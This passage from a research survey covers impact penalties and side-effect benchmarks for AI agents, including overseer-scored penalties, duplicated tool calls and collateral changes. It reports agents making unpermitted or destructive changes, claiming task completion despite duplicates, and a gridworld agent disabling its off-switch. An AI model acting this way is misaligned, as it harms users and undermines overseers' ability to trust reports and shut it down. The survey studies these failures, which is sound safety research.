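These results are encouraging, but the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. When every episode used a new level, side effects increased, though they stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. The score also doesn't separate side effects from interference, since destroying a green pattern and stopping it from developing both count as changing it.

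Five years later, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. One reason it gives is that these measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which is seldom possible in open-ended settings.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers (which can be weaker models) that score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent then picks the action with the highest score of its own minus λ times the penalty.

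They also let λ adjust itself:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and in the simplest case the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level on average if one step in 20 is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

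One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The last column shows the reward from choosing between the most cautious policy and the unpenalized one by a coin toss before each game, with the coin weighted to give the same violation rate. This comparison is not in the paper.

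| Setting | Violations | Reward | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 54.0 |

In the other test, a coding agent offered three solutions to each of 300 software problems, and the most thorough one often contained a planted flaw. With α = 0.05, the system with the penalty accepted flawed solutions in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. A coin toss that accepted flawed solutions at the same rate would have solved 13.5%. With α = 0.25, the system solved 19.7%, and the coin toss would have solved 18.5%.

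Violation rates close to the target are therefore weak evidence that the penalty detects harm. Even poor overseers would produce them, because λ would rise until the agent fell back on the baseline often enough to meet the target. The overseers do seem to help in the games at the two looser targets, though rewards varied a lot between runs. On the coding problems, they gained only a few solutions.

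The method is a practical way to set λ when harms are frequent and someone notices them. Because λ rises only after a violation, the method is much less useful for rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge.

### Agents that use tools

Many language-model agents act by calling functions that send email, charge payment cards or delete files. Several evaluations from 2026 measure the side effects of these agents, mostly without applying an impact penalty.

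*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied what agents do when a tool gives an unclear response. For example, if an agent's request to charge a customer times out, the charge may have failed, may have gone through, or may still be in progress. Li simulated six services, injected faults, and recorded every effect in a ledger that the agents could not see. The agents were instructed to do everything exactly once.

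| What happened to the request | Share of cases in which frontier models duplicated it |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It was still under way and succeeded 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The better models check whether a request succeeded before repeating it. This works if only the confirmation got lost, but if the request is still under way, the check finds nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request still duplicated it, because they could not know how long the delay would be. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless the delay has a known limit.

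This is a serious problem for impact penalties, since a failed request and a delayed one look the same to the agent when it has to decide. Changing the tools worked much better. An idempotency key is a label that makes a service carry out a request only once, however often it arrives. When every tool that needed keys accepted them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents usually asked the human operator when a service had no way to check whether a request had gone through, so they duplicated fewer actions on those services (13%) than on services with a way to check (about 30%). In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

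Even looking at something can remove an option, as when a test uses up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents notice this, using 60 short stories about time travel. The agent can read records and then go back to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance requires a dragon head that people forget to load onto a van 7 times in 10. The agent can go back and load it. But if the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left, it will probably see the head still in the hall, and then it can no longer load the head. Looking first lowers its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

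In the 30 stories with a trap of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule, since after reading a trap they almost always gave up the blocked change or said that it would fail. A reminder under every record that reading could make some changes impossible cut their rates to 1–6%. The stories are artificial, but they expose a gap in measures that count only changes to the outside world, because reading the photo changes nothing there. A measure of lost options would register the read if the agent's state includes what it has read.

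Zhang cites two benchmarks that test for side effects of tool use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the permitted changes, and any other change counts as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series may cancel the whole series. Eleven models made unpermitted changes in 15.2% of their runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unpermitted change.

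In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) rescored runs from an existing benchmark that checks only final results. They compared each run with a reference solution and counted extra calls, particularly to 24 functions they had labelled destructive. Llama-xLAM-2-8B had the best official score in the basic category, 77.0%, but this fell to 62.5% when unrequested destructive calls and duplicate actions counted as failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook it, falling only from 71.5% to 69.0%. Telling models which functions were destructive made no measurable difference to any of the eight tested.

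They also describe two older benchmarks, WorkBench and AppWorld, which check the databases an agent leaves behind. The tests differ in what they compare the agent's behaviour with:

| Test | Standard of comparison | What counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLife | The same level without the agent | Distance between the two, for green cells |
| WorkBench | The correct changes to the database | Any difference, as a yes-or-no flag |
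| AppWorld | Checks on the final database | Unintended changes that the checks catch |
| CAREFUL-Bench | A reference solution and a list of destructive functions | Extra calls, especially to functions on the list |
| SABench | A list of permitted changes | Any other change |
| Li's ledger | How often each effect should happen | Any excess, even if the agent undoes it, and damage to other records |

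Only SafeLife measures distance from what would have happened without the agent. WorkBench and CAREFUL-Bench use a correct solution as the baseline, and CAREFUL-Bench adds a list of actions to avoid. SABench instead lists what is allowed. Such lists are easier to check than a distance, but someone has to write one for every task. SABench and CAREFUL-Bench also cannot reveal interference like that in the sushi example, because nobody else changes the calendars or files while the agent works.

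### Can an impact measure be neutral about values?

One of Turner's requirements for impact measures is that they should not depend on how the world is represented. If a measure also needed no information about human values, a designer could use it without first working out what people want. Krakovna doubts that a measure can be both value-neutral and useful. Others reply that a measure doesn't have to be fully neutral, as long as specifying it is easier than learning all human values.

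Random auxiliary goals still depend on how the designer describes the world, even though their success seems to favour neutrality. Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and a robot can settle in the best state it can reach. If the description has one state with the vase intact and one with it broken, breaking the vase lowers the expected best reward from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 0.17. If it distinguishes eight flower arrangements in the intact vase, the expected best reward falls from 9/10 to 1/2, a loss of 0.40. Dividing the states more finely therefore more than doubles the loss, although renaming them would not change it.

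Turner and colleagues found a related effect in SafeLife when they replaced the trained network with a random summary of the picture. The penalty still roughly halved side effects in the task with random growth, but it reduced them only slightly in the other tasks. This may be partly because the agent found the new auxiliary reward harder to learn.

In CAREFUL-Bench, Kovalenko and Redchych needed no value judgments to identify which functions change data. They ran each of 128 functions, compared the data before and after, and found that 49 changed something. Deciding which changes were destructive did take judgment, and the four annotators, two of them language models, all agreed on only 38 of the 49. They disagreed, for example, about overwriting a file and removing an empty folder. Claude Haiku 5.5 made between 70 and 201 unrequested destructive calls, depending on whose list of destructive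 functions one uses, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. This supports the modest reply to Krakovna when the aim is to compare agents. A penalty requires more than a stable ranking, because the size of the count affects how an agent weighs the penalty against reward.

Another objection to neutral measures is that they penalize good side effects, such as catching a falling vase. Overman and Bayati's method also does this. An action that every overseer rates three points above the baseline incurs the same penalty as one they all rate three points below it.

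One answer is to penalize only harmful effects, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does by counting only decreases in estimated value. But in the gridworlds, the agent that ignored gains disabled its off-switch. Another answer is to learn the penalty from people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns from feedback which side effects are bad, then reduces them as far as a permitted loss of task performance allows. This gives up neutrality, which seems reasonable where people can give enough feedback.

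By design, SABench penalizes some changes that a thoughtful assistant might have made. If an agent answers a customer's email and also comments on the linked support ticket, the comment counts against it. Three outside annotators agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes for which they had a clear majority, but some cases remained contested. An agent can avoid the problem by asking first. Instructing three models to confirm their actions reduced collateral damage by 52–71%, but the share of users' goals they met also fell by 13–17 percentage points.

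Agents also seldom ask for permission unprompted. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who answered such requests, yet of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than 6 with every such action confirmed. Better training might fix this for an office assistant, whose user could then approve any helpful extras, but a robot next to a falling vase has no time to ask.
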